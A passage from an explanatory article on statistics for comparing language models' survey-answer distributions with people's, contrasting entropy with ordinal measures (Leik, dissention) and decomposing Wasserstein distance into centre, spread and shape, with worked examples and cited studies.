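Sorting questions by entropy is misleading when the answer options have an order. If half the public strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees, the normalised entropy on a five-point scale is only 0.43. A plot like SimBench's would place this polarised question among those on which people mostly agree.

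Fröhling and colleagues therefore used normalised entropy only for unordered options. For ordered ones, they used dissention, a measure that William Tastle and Mark Wierman developed. It scores the options from 1 upwards and is calculated as

Dis = −Σ p × log₂(1 − |x − μ| / d)

where x is an option's score, μ is the mean score and d is the distance between the two ends of the scale. Answers at the mean add nothing, and answers far from it add the most. The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when half the people are at each end.

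The sociologist Robert Leik had proposed a simpler measure in 1966. For each boundary between neighbouring options, he took the share of answers below it or above it, whichever is smaller. He then added up these shares and multiplied the sum by 2/(K − 1), where K is the number of options, so that the measure also runs from 0 to 1.

The two-peaked and single-peaked answers to the library question show how this measure differs from entropy. In the two-peaked (polarised) group, the smaller shares at the four boundaries are 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. They add up to 1.65, which gives a score of 0.83. In the single-peaked group, where answers cluster around the middle, the shares are 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, which gives a score of 0.38.

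| Answers | Normalised entropy | Leik | Dissention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-peaked | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Even split | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Skewed, or its mirror image | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Single-peaked | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Entropy is the same for the two-peaked and single-peaked groups, while both ordinal measures are more than twice as high for the two-peaked group. Like Wasserstein distance in its usual form, both ordinal measures treat the steps on the scale as equal. Dissention does this explicitly by assigning scores, and Leik's measure does it implicitly, because the sum of the smaller shares is the average number of steps from the median answer.

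Neither measure can distinguish the skewed answers from their mirror image, but that doesn't matter for sorting questions by disagreement, because a public that is 70% in favour is as divided as one that is 70% against.

### Too narrow or too broad?

The sign of the entropy gap shows whether a model's answers vary too little or too much, which a divergence can't do because it is never negative. On the library question, a model that always says "agree" and a model that answers at random are the same Wasserstein distance from people's answers, but their entropy gaps are −2.01 and +0.31 bits. A positive gap also shows when a model has lowered its KL divergence just by spreading its answers evenly.

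Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, report a signed difference in standard deviation alongside Wasserstein distance. They asked GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions for 20 demographic groups. On average, the standard deviation was 0.423 lower than people's when the model answered as one group member at a time, and 0.042 higher when it stated percentages for the whole group. Stated percentages had the lower Wasserstein distance in 77% of comparisons. The distance alone would have identified the better method, but it would not have shown that the two methods err in opposite directions.

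The sign can also change how to interpret a good score. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares models' predictions with people's answers to six survey questions in 12 countries. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest Wasserstein distance of any model, but it was also the only one whose answers varied more than people's, with 1.22 times the human spread. Every model with further training gave answers that varied less than people's, and the one that most often predicted the right answer had half the human spread. Someone who chose the base model to study polarisation because of its low distance would probably overestimate disagreement.

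Both of these studies measured spread with the standard deviation, which is safer than entropy on ordered scales. If people's answers are spread evenly over the options and a model's are split equally between the two ends, the entropy gap makes the model look too narrow, even though its standard deviation is larger than people's. The entropy gap remains the natural choice for options that have no order, such as political parties or airports.

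### How much people and models differ, and how

Wei Ji Ma and Benjamin Peters make a more general case for summary numbers in *A neural network walks into a lab*, their paper on using neural networks as models of human behaviour. They accept that the most complete comparison uses the whole distribution of responses to each stimulus, and that KL divergence is a formal way to make it. But KL divergence is often hard to estimate, and it gives the size of the difference between people and a model without showing what the difference is. It also counts every kind of difference, including those caused by lapses of attention or slips of the hand, which may not interest a researcher studying how people recognise objects. They therefore recommend a set of summary statistics chosen for the research question. One example is a table of which objects get mistaken for which, which is useful because two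 systems can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

They do not discuss entropy, but it fits their description of a statistic that reduces a distribution to one aspect of interest. KL divergence is a sum over options, so for one question a researcher can look at its terms to see where the difference lies. This is impractical for 500 questions with different options, whereas an average entropy gap still has a clear meaning. However, the argument only supports using summary statistics in addition to a divergence, because a model can match people on several of these statistics and still favour different answers.

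Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) applied this approach in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. They had 11 models repeat nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' and people's decisions. To explain the distance, they also calculated the absolute differences in mean and standard deviation. For LLaMA-70B, the difference in standard deviation came to more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the experiments, while the difference in mean dominated in two others. People's orders for a high-profit product, for example, covered a wide range, but the models kept choosing the same few quantities.

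The 70% is not a share in the strict sense, because the two differences don't generally add up to the Wasserstein distance. An exact split exists for a version of the distance that averages the squares of the moves:

W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + remainder

The remainder is zero only if the two distributions have the same shape apart from their centre and width.

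| Comparison | Centre | Spread | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed and mirror image | 3.24 | 0 | 0.76 | 4.00 |
| Two-peaked and single-peaked | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.10 |

In the second comparison, nearly half of the total comes from shape, which neither the mean nor the standard deviation captures.

Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao also told LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before each decision. In the stock-ordering experiment, this raised its average order from 9.2 to 10.0 units under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under another, closer to people's averages. But across the experiments, the instruction mainly changed the mean and did little to correct the spread, which was the most common problem.
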